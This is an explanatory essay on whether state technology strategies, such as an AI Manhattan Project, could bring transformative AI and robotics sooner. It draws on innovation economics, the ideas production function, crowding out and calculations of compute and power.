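# Can national technology strategies bring transformative AI and robotics sooner? The evidence on state investment in frontier technology

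## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A national technology strategy is a government plan that names priority technologies and directs money, rules or purchases towards them. Such plans have become common again. The *Industrial policy handbook* from the OECD, which compares the economic policies of its mostly rich member countries, describes a steep rise in newly announced industrial policy measures over the past decade. It cites slow productivity growth, supply chains that proved fragile during the COVID-19 pandemic, and worries about economic security in semiconductors and critical raw materials. France drew up its France 2030 plan using an OECD framework that, according to the OECD's *Industrial policy*, separates the design of a strategy from the choice of instruments to carry it out. China has a long series of plans, including Made in China 2025, which aims for leadership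 in ten manufacturing sectors. The critical essay *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* recounts that in 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress to study relations with China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental task.

Governments hope that national technology strategies will get a technology developed sooner and get it developed at home. A strategy can achieve either goal without the other. For example, a country that builds up an industry already thriving abroad helps its own firms but adds little to what the world already has. If its public research instead gives foreign firms something they need to develop a technology, everyone gets that technology sooner, though the country itself may still end up behind its foreign competitors.

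The frontier is the most advanced level of a technology reached anywhere in the world, and catch-up means reaching a level that others have already reached. Catch-up is much easier to plan because somebody has already proved that the product works. A ministry can specify what it wants, and its firms can buy a sample, license a design or hire people who have built one before. At the frontier nobody can write the specification, and some of the money will go to approaches that fail. A government's record at catch-up is therefore weak evidence about what it can do at the frontier. This matters a good deal for China, where policy has shifted from growth and catch-up towards national security, self-reliance and frontier leadership, according to *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026).

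### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which explained it in two blog posts in 2016. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who meet the definition take it to mean something far smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history to show the scale he meant. These measures changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than they did with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), written for economists, keeps the comparison and adds that the change would take much less time.

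Definitions of transformative AI vary. The survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) defined it as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. This is harder to check than it sounds, because it is unclear what counts as economically useful work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, raised that objection to an earlier definition of the same type. They also said it was far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like in practice, and proposed three levels of transformation instead of a single threshold. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some writers use the term for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine.

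This looseness matters when governments discuss AI. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, opens with the Industrial Revolution and raises the possibility that AI could bring a second "Great Divergence" between nations. It then leaves AGI mostly aside and collects estimates of what narrower AI might add to GDP. These run from about 1 per cent to 45 per cent, mostly over ten years or so. Five of the eight estimates of the effect on the level of GDP lie wholly below 14 per cent, the boost the chapter attributes to the earlier information technology revolution. A strategy could therefore achieve all the gains estimated in those five studies without bringing about transformative AI in Muehlhauser's sense.

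Defining transformative AI by its effects also means that its date depends on both invention and diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy after its invention. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises the economist Ben Jones's argument that even unlimited machine intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption. A state might therefore bring transformative AI forward by shortening those waits, even if it improved no models. This would be hard to see as it happened, because the standard measure of technical progress is total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. The White House chapter calls this a lagging indicator because many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology investments of the 1970s and 1980s.

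Robotics and biotechnology have no threshold that is as widely used. In those fields, the date at issue is usually when a particular capability first appears anywhere, such as a robot that can work in an unfamiliar home or a cure for a given disease.

### Met, caused, moved

Arguments about state programmes often conflate three claims: that a programme met its targets, that it caused the result, and that it made the technology arrive sooner worldwide rather than only raising one country's rank.

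One can check the record to see whether a programme met its targets, such as a promised localisation rate (the share of a product or component that domestic producers supply). But officials choose the targets, and an industry that was already growing will meet a modest one without the programme's help. To show that the programme caused the result, one needs the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme. To show that it brought the technology sooner for the world as a whole, one also needs a counterfactual for everyone else, including foreign firms working on the same technology.

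Suppose that firms in one country spend $100 million a year on research into a robot hand as deft as a human one, and that the hand will work once total spending reaches $1 billion. Without government support, the firms would finish in ten years, which is the counterfactual. The government then offers grants of $40 million a year. The firms cut their own spending to $90 million because the state is paying for some projects that they would have funded themselves. The grants also make employers compete for the same few engineers, which raises research costs by 4 per cent. The country now spends $130 million a year but gets only as much research as $125 million would have bought before.

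Both losses are forms of crowding out, in which public spending displaces private spending or raises the price of scarce inputs such as researchers and chips. The remainder is additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have occurred without public support. Here, grants of $40 million a year add $25 million of research a year, and the hand arrives in year eight, two years sooner than it would have without them. An official who counted the whole $40 million as extra research would claim that the grants saved nearly three years.

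If the government had promised a domestically made hand within nine years, it has met its target, and the programme has brought the country's date forward by two years. But if a foreign firm was going to finish in year seven regardless, the programme has cut the country's lag from three years to one without changing the world's date. The programme may also produce a spillover, a benefit of research that goes to people or firms other than those who paid for it. If the subsidised engineers publish a sensor design and the foreign firm uses it to finish six months earlier, the programme has brought the world's date forward by half a year, and the country trails by eighteen months instead of twelve.

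The case is generous in one respect: it gives the hand a known price in research. Nobody has such a price for transformative AI.

### What a state can actually do

The OECD handbook groups policy instruments by what they affect. Grants, tax relief and finance increase firms' capacity to invest. Training, public research and infrastructure improve their access to inputs. Public purchasing and product standards affect demand. Delay is a useful fourth category for a question about timing, because some projects have money, staff and customers but are still waiting for a permit.

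| Instrument | What the state does | What changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Pays part of the bill for research or a factory | Money, for projects that officials pick |
| Tax relief | Taxes firms less when they spend on research or equipment | Money, for projects that firms pick |
| Cheap credit and land | Lends below the market rate, sells or leases sites at a discount | Money; with land, also an input |
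| Equity funds | Buys stakes in firms and shares their losses and gains | Money, for risks that lenders avoid |
| Purchasing | Promises to buy the product, sometimes before it exists | Demand |
| State laboratories | Employs researchers and runs costly equipment | Inputs: knowledge and trained people |
| Mandates | Orders firms, banks or agencies to buy, lend or build in a certain way | Demand or inputs, largely at others' expense |
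| Permits | Speeds up approval of data centres, factories or clinical trials | Delay |
| Power | Builds electricity supply or gives projects priority on the grid | An input, and delay |

China's version of the equity fund is the government guidance fund, a state-backed fund that takes stakes in priority industries and tries to attract private capital.

Government purchasing, unlike a grant, gives a producer a guaranteed buyer, which lets it scale up and learn to make the product more cheaply as it produces more. ProMarket's *A new framework for better industrial policies* (2023) makes this case for demand-side tools and suggests that they may distort markets less than targeted subsidies do. Because producers learn by making the product, purchasing suits robots or chips already on the market better than a machine nobody has built yet.

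Mandates are the hardest form of state support to count. DiPippo and colleagues sort the Chinese system into 18 instruments in five channels. By their account, tighter local budgets after about 2021 or 2022 left less room for discretionary subsidies, and the state has relied more on directed credit, purchasing rules and guidance funds, which push much of the cost onto firms and institutions. Total support could therefore stay constant or even grow while subsidies fall. Economists have also not agreed on which interventions count as industrial policy, according to *An industrial policy framework for OECD countries*, and a ranking of countries by "state support" can depend heavily on what its compiler left out.

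Some instruments change who gets an input without increasing its supply. The American commission's proposal included a "DX" rating, a priority label under US defence procurement rules. It would put the government first in line for graphics processors, data centre capacity and electrical transformers, but would not give it the right to seize them. Such a rating speeds up AI only if the government makes better use of these inputs than the firms that would otherwise have had them. *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* asks what value the government would add.

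The instruments also depend on each other. A grant will not bring the technology sooner if the laboratory is waiting for a grid connection, and a quick permit does little for a firm that cannot raise money. The evidence is stronger for some instruments than for others. The OECD review *Are industrial policy instruments effective* found strong support for well-designed economic incentives to firms and for a good general business environment, but limited and inconclusive evidence on targeted and demand-side instruments, which governments increasingly use. National technology strategies are targeted by definition, so they rely largely on instruments with weaker evidence.

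### The private money already there

Public spending on AI adds to a very large amount of private spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to company forecasts at the end of October, added up in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). A public programme of $10 billion a year would equal about five days of that spending. The four companies' forecasts for 2026 came to a little over $640 billion in January, and *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reported a total of as much as $745 billion by the end of July. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). The four-company total is nearly three times its level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts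 tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

That comparison is a little unfair to the state. Capital spending covers warehouses as well as data centres. By Fitzgerald's figures, $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter went to its cloud business. Much of the computing capacity serves customers rather than training new models. A single training run costs far less than the buildings that house it. The White House chapter puts the cost of training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about $490 million, which many governments could afford. But that sum would buy roughly a model that somebody else already has, and training costs have been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

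The companies may also be limited by supply rather than money. Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. Meta attributed an earlier increase in its forecast partly to higher component prices, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. Crowding out through prices is most likely in these conditions, because extra government spending on the same chips will partly go into higher prices. Building power stations or training engineers would face this problem less directly, but both take years.

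No one knows how long the private spending will last, and what would happen without any given public programme depends on it. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely in 2027, but investors are less sure. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports a November survey by Bank of America in which 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. If private spending fell sharply, the same billion in public money would displace less of it and add more to the total.

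### What each kind of evidence can show about timing

Economic theory can identify the conditions under which public money speeds up invention, but not by how many years. Calculations for a national AI project estimate how many chips a budget would buy and how much training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) they would provide. Estimating a date for transformative AI from that compute is much less reliable. Case histories show how fast a determined state can move, though most are about programmes that became famous, and we can't observe what would have happened without them. Statistical studies provide better evidence about cause. A common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a supported group with the change in a similar unsupported group. If a programme brought a technology forward for the whole world, however, both groups would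 benefit, and the comparison would miss that shared gain. Field experiments, which assign the treatment at random, provide the strongest evidence about cause, usually on a narrow question. Current programmes provide recent figures on spending and output, but there is no similar unsupported case to compare them with, and most are too new to show any effect on when a technology arrives.

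## What economic theory says about public money and the pace of invention

The standard economic case for public research money is that firms do too little research because other people get much of the benefit. Two American economists who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, gave this argument its modern form. Richard Nelson's 1959 paper "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" dealt with research not aimed at a particular product. In his later *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, he wrote that such research makes possible an unpredictable but often large range of inventions. A firm that pays for the research can expect to own only a few of them.

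In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) extended the argument to invention in general and gave three reasons for underinvestment. Invention is risky, and nobody can fully insure against failure because an insured inventor would try less hard. The inventor can capture only part of the invention's value. And knowledge costs a lot to produce but almost nothing to reuse, so any price on it stops some people from using it.

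In Arrow's example, researchers discover through elaborate tests that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose benefits from the tests, as does a rival who goes on to try chemically related metals. No workable patent law could make them all pay. Selling the knowledge privately is also hard, because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Arrow expected private underinvestment to be worst in basic research, whose output is used only in other research.

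He also found, tentatively, a bias against major inventions. Suppose an inventor licenses a cheaper production process to a competitive industry. If the saving is small, the inventor earns most by charging a royalty equal to the whole saving, and the product's price doesn't change. If the saving is large, the inventor earns most by letting the price fall, which gives customers a benefit that the inventor cannot collect. An invention can therefore benefit society by more than it cost and still lose money for the inventor, and a transformative technology would be an extreme case.

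Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies outside the profit system should finance research. He was less sure how much they should spend, and thought the best guide would be the returns on past research. Economists still use past returns as a guide, most recently in a US Congressional Budget Office working paper that the blog Conversable Economist (2026) describes.

Some critics, such as Terence Kealey, reject the whole case for state funding. Kealey holds that industry and philanthropy would pay for the research society needs, and that the case for state funding relies on a false "linear model" in which pure science comes first and technology follows. Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research in the Second World War, did argue that way when he urged the government in 1945 to keep funding science in peacetime, as the Cato Institute (2020) recounts. In Issues in Science and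 Technology's *A Science Funding Contrarian*, Nelson concedes the point about Bush but calls Kealey's conclusion wrongheaded. Arrow's argument does not depend on the linear model, because it assumes only that knowledge spreads to people who did not pay for it.

### Does the argument hold for AI?

The big technology companies' capital spending, over $700 billion this year, shows that they expect high private returns, but Arrow's argument is about the gap between private and social returns. That gap seems to exist in AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that asked people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots. The answers implied that users gain substantially more than the companies earn.

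Risk is a weaker argument for public funding here. Arrow noted that shareholders can spread their risk across firms, and that a large corporation with many projects, each small relative to its revenue, in effect insures itself. Amazon and Microsoft fit that description fairly well. Specialist AI companies have less revenue to absorb losses, but outside investors have been willing to cover most of their spending.

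Competition can also make firms spend too much. If two companies race to release similar models, the winner may gain billions by releasing its model a month earlier, while the world gains only an extra month's use of it. Some of their spending then goes toward taking each other's customers. A firm that would not bear all the harm from an accident or misuse also has a reason to move faster than society would want. Spillovers justify public support for faster development only if their benefits outweigh their harms.

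The traditional argument is strongest for research that gets published. Arrow pointed out that the better a firm keeps its knowledge to itself, the less use everyone else makes of it. AI companies now keep a good deal to themselves. For example, Cunningham and colleagues could find no data on how much these companies spend on running AI systems for their own research. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) still favoured universities and public laboratories for basic research because they are more used to publishing what they find. The theoretical case is therefore stronger for funding open research than for subsidising another large model.

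Even so, officials would struggle to find AI research that firms are sure to neglect. Nelson lists computer science among the fields in which the search for understanding and the search for useful results go together. His study of the transistor had changed his mind about this. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, built an amplifier that worked, though not in the way they had predicted. That private company paid for both the device and the theory, which Shockley developed afterwards.

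### The ideas production function

The market-failure argument says that firms do too little research, but not how much sooner a technology would arrive if the state paid for more. For that, economists use an equation known as the ideas production function:

dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^φ

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. In Cunningham and colleagues' AI version, A is algorithmic efficiency, so it doubles when a new method reaches the same capability with half the training compute. S is research input (people and equipment), and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

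The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles progress. Economists usually set it below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. They may help, since each new idea can be combined with all the old ones, an argument the San Francisco Fed attributes to "new growth theory". They may also hinder, if people find the easy ideas first. φ is positive when the help outweighs the hindrance, but it must reach 1 for a constant research effort to keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. Below 1, the growth rate falls unless research input keeps rising.

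The best-known evidence on φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Its most famous case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip density. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

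A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that there is no reason to treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, the next one adds over 30 million times as much density as the first did, and achieving that with 18 times the researchers could equally be seen as a triumph. The equation is consistent with both views. If λ is 1, these figures imply a φ of about 0.8, which means that past discoveries have helped enormously, but not quite enough for a fixed number of researchers to keep density doubling at the same rate.

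### What doubling the research would do

The robot hand in the earlier example cost a fixed sum to develop, so each real dollar of research brought it equally closer. When λ is below 1, each additional dollar speeds progress by less. If λ is 0.5 and a government doubles research input, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and work that would have taken five years takes about 3.5.

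This result does not depend on φ. Dividing the equation by A^φ and adding up over time shows that moving from one level of technology to another takes a fixed total of S^λ. A low φ makes that total larger and the wait longer, but doubling the input still shortens the wait by the same proportion. That proportion depends heavily on λ, and nobody has a reliable value of λ for AI research. Doubling the input cuts the five years to 2.5 if λ is 1, but only to 4.2 if λ is 0.25.

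If 40 per cent of the new money only raises wages, research input rises by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 1.26, and the five years shorten to about four.

So far the example has assumed that research would otherwise stay constant, but AI research is growing very fast. Based on the growth in staff and chips, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort roughly triples each year. If a government kept total effort at twice what it would otherwise have been, research would run only seven or eight months ahead of its existing path, so the government could not bring any goal forward by more than that.

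| Public programme | Real research input | Time to make five years' progress if other research is constant | Time if other research triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 years | 5 years |
| Doubles spending | 2 | 3.5 years | 4.4 years |
| Doubles spending, 40% goes into wages | 1.6 | 4 years | 4.6 years |

The last column also does not show the cost. To keep matching research that triples each year, the government would have to spend 81 times as much after four years as it did at the start. The same programme would save far more time in a field where private research is flat.

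### How much of the money turns into wages

Public research spending can raise scientists' wages instead of producing more research, because most of it pays salaries and the number of trained scientists responds only slowly to demand. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used US survey data on pay and found that federal research spending significantly raised the wages of scientists and engineers, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

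If an estimate is 30 to 50 per cent too high, the true effect is between two-thirds and about three-quarters of it. Treated as a leak, the shortfall is 23 to 33 per cent of the money, somewhat less than the 40 per cent in the example, and the five years would shrink to about 3.8 or 3.9. Firms outside the programme also lose, because they pay the higher wages without getting grants. Goolsbee regarded this as direct crowding out of private invention.

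His data are from an earlier period and mostly cover other fields, so the size of the leak in AI is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' pay made up only about a third of the cost of developing the models, which limits the wage effect but not the similar pressure on chip prices.

This kind of loss can shrink over time because higher pay attracts people into the field, but universities have to train them. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that research subsidies work only if the supply of scientists responds, and that universities limit that response.

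### When AI does the research

In the basic equation, S is set from outside, by people deciding how much research to do. If AI systems do some of the research, better technology also increases S. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. For this to happen, the effect of better AI on research has to raise φ from below 1 to above 1.

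They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The loop then has three links:

- Research to algorithms. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing roughly threefold a year, so they assume that doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency.
- Algorithms to capability. Their estimate works out at about 4.5 index points for each doubling of efficiency.
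- Capability to research. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to at least double research effort, which takes about 15 per cent a point.

There is almost no direct evidence on the last link, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent a point, compounded, which on these numbers is not yet enough to make the feedback self-sustaining.

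Weaker feedback still amplifies an initial gain. At 9 per cent a point, if a public programme raised algorithmic efficiency by 1 per cent, the resulting improvement in AI researchers would add nearly 0.6 per cent, then about 0.3 per cent more, and so on. The total gain would eventually reach about 2.4 per cent. At 15 per cent a point, the additions would stop shrinking.

Feedback increases how much progress public money buys by a given date, but it also brings the goal closer for everyone, which leaves less time to save. With λ at 0.5 and other research constant, doubling research cuts a five-year wait by almost 18 months. If feedback had already shortened the wait to two years, the same doubling would save only seven months. But a seven-month lead would be worth more than before, because faster progress opens a larger gap in capability over the same period. Strong feedback could therefore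 make public money matter more for which country leads than for when the technology arrives.

All of this is very uncertain. The 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful in research, so the current figure may be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's AI use rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day by late August. Two of the economists, writing for the research organisation METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

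Bottlenecks could also end an acceleration early. AI researchers still need chips to run experiments, and some algorithms improve only at large scale. AI may also get very good at tasks with quick, checkable answers, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at the messier work that would transform an economy. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would help robotics and biotechnology less, because much of their research requires physical laboratories.

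A government might affect the feedback more by changing how knowledge spreads than by paying for more research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same kind of loop and finds that more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. But if organisations share their improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. A programme that required open publication would then bring transformative AI sooner than one that kept its results secret, but it would give the country that funded it less of a lead. It would also spread any dangers of a sudden acceleration more widely.

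### Can officials choose well?

A market failure justifies state action only if the state can do better than the market. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) reviews the standard reasons for thinking that it sometimes can. Besides spillovers, these include coordination failures, in which one firm's investment is profitable only if others invest too, and public inputs that a particular industry needs, such as specialised training or infrastructure.

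A factory for cheap robot joints, for example, makes money only if robot makers order in bulk, but robot makers cannot sell in bulk until joints are cheap. A state can break this deadlock by guaranteeing purchases. Large firms can sometimes break it themselves by making the joints in-house or signing long contracts, so the case for the state is weaker where companies are as rich as those in AI. The case is stronger where the obstacle is something other than money, such as a permit, which a company cannot grant itself. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

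Opponents of industrial policy mostly accept that market failures exist. They object on practical grounds that officials know less than firms about which projects will work, and that firms that stand to gain will lobby for the money. This second problem, known as capture, can keep a programme going long after it has stopped being useful.

Honest officials can also face bad incentives. Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, argues that governments should reward programme managers for funding socially valuable projects and penalise them, or at least not reward them, for backing ones that firms would have paid for anyway. He thinks this would be difficult to do. A manager who wants a good record will prefer projects that look likely to succeed, which are often the ones private investors like too. The programme can then report many successes while adding very little to what would have happened without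 it.

Charles Hitch, another RAND economist, described a related problem in a comment published with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, American aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the military tested them and bought the best. By the early 1960s a new aircraft or missile cost between $500 million and $2 billion to develop, so the Air Force chose among drawings instead. Companies had a strong incentive to promise too much, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic proposals, and competition ended once it had chosen. A government that picks one company to build a frontier AI system would face much the same problems.

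Maloney and Nayyar (2017), in *Industrial Policy, Information, and Government Capacity*, a World Bank paper, point out that broad policies, like targeted ones, risk capture and incompetence. They still prefer broad policies when the two are equally difficult, because economists have found more convincing market failures to justify them. Juhász and Lane (2024), in *The Political Economy of Industrial Policy*, are more optimistic. They argue that government failure is not inevitable, and that it becomes more likely when a state attempts policies it lacks the capacity to carry out.

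Juhász and colleagues say that recent studies are, on the whole, more favourable to industrial policy than older ones, which mostly reported correlations. Some of that evidence comes from East Asia, where governments were largely catching up, so it is weaker evidence on whether officials can choose well among unproven technologies.

The two sides disagree less about tasks that do not require picking a technology. Extra electricity supply or more trained engineers will be useful whichever approach to AI succeeds. A single project on the scale of Apollo has to commit to a design at some point, but Arrow's paper gives a reason to delay that commitment. Early in a line of research, nobody has good grounds for preferring one approach over another, so Arrow recommended starting with a wide variety of studies, sharing results among them and dropping the weaker ones as evidence comes in. Some of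 the duplication that lowers λ therefore protects against choosing the wrong approach. Removing it too soon makes a programme look more efficient but leaves it with fewer alternatives if its chosen approach fails.

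## Calculations of how much sooner a national AI project could deliver

Training compute is easier to count than research effort, and because chips have prices, a budget converts fairly directly into a quantity of computing. Berg and Ho (2025) made that conversion for an American project in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the chips, power and money behind AI. They concluded that a project could bring the compute trend forward by about two years, but they did not recommend one or predict that it would happen.

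### How the estimate works

The US government would start the imagined project, which would gather the private sector's AI chips under one organisation and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. The Manhattan Project's peak share was 0.4 per cent, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and Apollo's was 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion.

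Suppose the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 per cent going on hardware. In the first year each dollar of hardware buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second, and chips improve by 30 per cent a year after that. The three years of purchases then add up to:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 operations a second

That equals about 17 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Berg and Ho assume the chips run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. They then double the result because training can use faster, less precise arithmetic. The total is 1.2 × 10^29 floating-point operations (FLOP).

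They also calculated a figure in a second way. They estimated that the United States already had about $99 billion of AI hardware and that American buyers were on course to add about $230 billion a year. A project with all of this hardware would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s and could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 lies between the two results. That is about 500 times the compute of the largest training run they knew of and 10,000 times that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

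In the 27-million-chip version, the government adds no chips to those American firms were already going to buy. The market was expected to spend roughly as much as an Apollo-sized budget, and the project takes over the chips bought with that money.

The two years come from comparing this run with the trend. An earlier Epoch report asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade, and Berg and Ho's project would reach a similar scale by the end of 2027. The gap depends on the growth rate. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run of known size is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029, almost two years after the project. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now puts growth at fivefold a year. At that rate, compute would reach the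 same level in spring 2029, which reduces the project's lead to about 15 months.

### Converting compute into time

A short formula covers all such cases. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year and a project multiplies it by m, then the project reaches any given level of compute earlier by:

years gained = ln(m) / ln(g)

This is the number of years that ordinary growth would take to produce the same multiplication.

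Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would multiply the compute behind the largest project by four or five. If compute grows fourfold a year, that equals 12 to 14 months of growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading American developers together used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI, the largest user, had 1.74 million of these. Merging all five would have given OpenAI's researchers 3.5 times as much compute, slightly less than the increase Berg and Ho estimated.

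New money has much less effect because companies already spend so much. Adding $244 billion to the roughly $725 billion that the four big technology companies plan to spend this year would raise the total by 34%.

| What the project does | m | Gain if compute grows 4× a year | Gain if it grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools compute, Berg and Ho's upper figure | 5 | 14 months | 12 months |
| Pools compute, Berg and Ho's lower figure | 4 | 12 months | 10 months |
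| Pools the five developers' compute at end-2025 | 3.5 | 11 months | 9 months |
| Adds $244 billion a year | 1.34 | 2.5 months | 2.2 months |
| Adds $122 billion a year | 1.17 | 1.3 months | 1.2 months |

The spending rows assume that public money doesn't displace private spending and that the largest training run grows in proportion to total spending. If private spending doubled and the public budget stayed at $244 billion, the gain would fall from 2.5 months to 1.3. The $725 billion includes some spending on things other than AI, which makes the gain look too small, but it leaves out many other companies, which has the opposite effect. The gain from the same public budget would be less than two months when measured against worldwide AI investment of nearly $1 trillion.

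Multiplying training compute by a given amount would save more time if private compute were growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, spending $244 billion would save almost four months, and pooling four times as much compute would save a year and a half.

Pooling can happen only once, and companies are already doing some of it themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by xAI, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. If one company came to hold half of all the compute available for pooling, a merger would only double its supply, which would save six months if compute grows fourfold a year.

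None of this reaches two years, which requires a multiplier of 16 at fourfold annual growth. Pooling supplies a factor of four or five. Most of the rest has to come from using every chip for a single training run for 100 days, which companies do not do. OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about equally between research and serving customers, and most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. On Berg and Ho's assumptions about speed, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 24 times the Grok 4 run. One company could therefore have moved more than two years ahead along the known trend by stopping all its other computing. The second year of Berg and Ho's gain depends less on state resources than on a willingness to stop that other work.

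### How much power the chips would need

Berg and Ho estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, somewhat more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 GW. Their stated assumptions imply a much higher number. A server with eight H100s uses 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and cooling and other overheads add 10 per cent. At that rate, 27 million chips would need about 38 GW. Berg and Ho also assume that chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. If the project's average chip is two years better than an H100, the project would need about 19 GW. Getting from 19 GW to roughly their figure requires multiplying by 0.4, their utilisation rate.

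Utilisation here means the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It belongs in the compute calculation but is a poor guide to electricity use. A chip at 40 per cent utilisation spends much of the remaining time moving data or waiting for other chips, and it draws well over 40 per cent of its rated power while it does so. The grid connection also has to cover peak power demand. Without the 0.4 utilisation factor, Berg and Ho's figure becomes 18.5 GW.

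Figures for existing and planned data centres suggest that computing power equal to 27 million H100s would need well over 7.4 GW. Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and its computing equipment needs about 946 MW. At the same ratio, 27 million would need 17 GW before cooling. Meta's planned Hyperion site should need less power per H100 equivalent because its chips will be newer, and its projected figures imply about 12 GW. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW when they equalled 15 million H100s, which scales to over 18 GW for 27 million.

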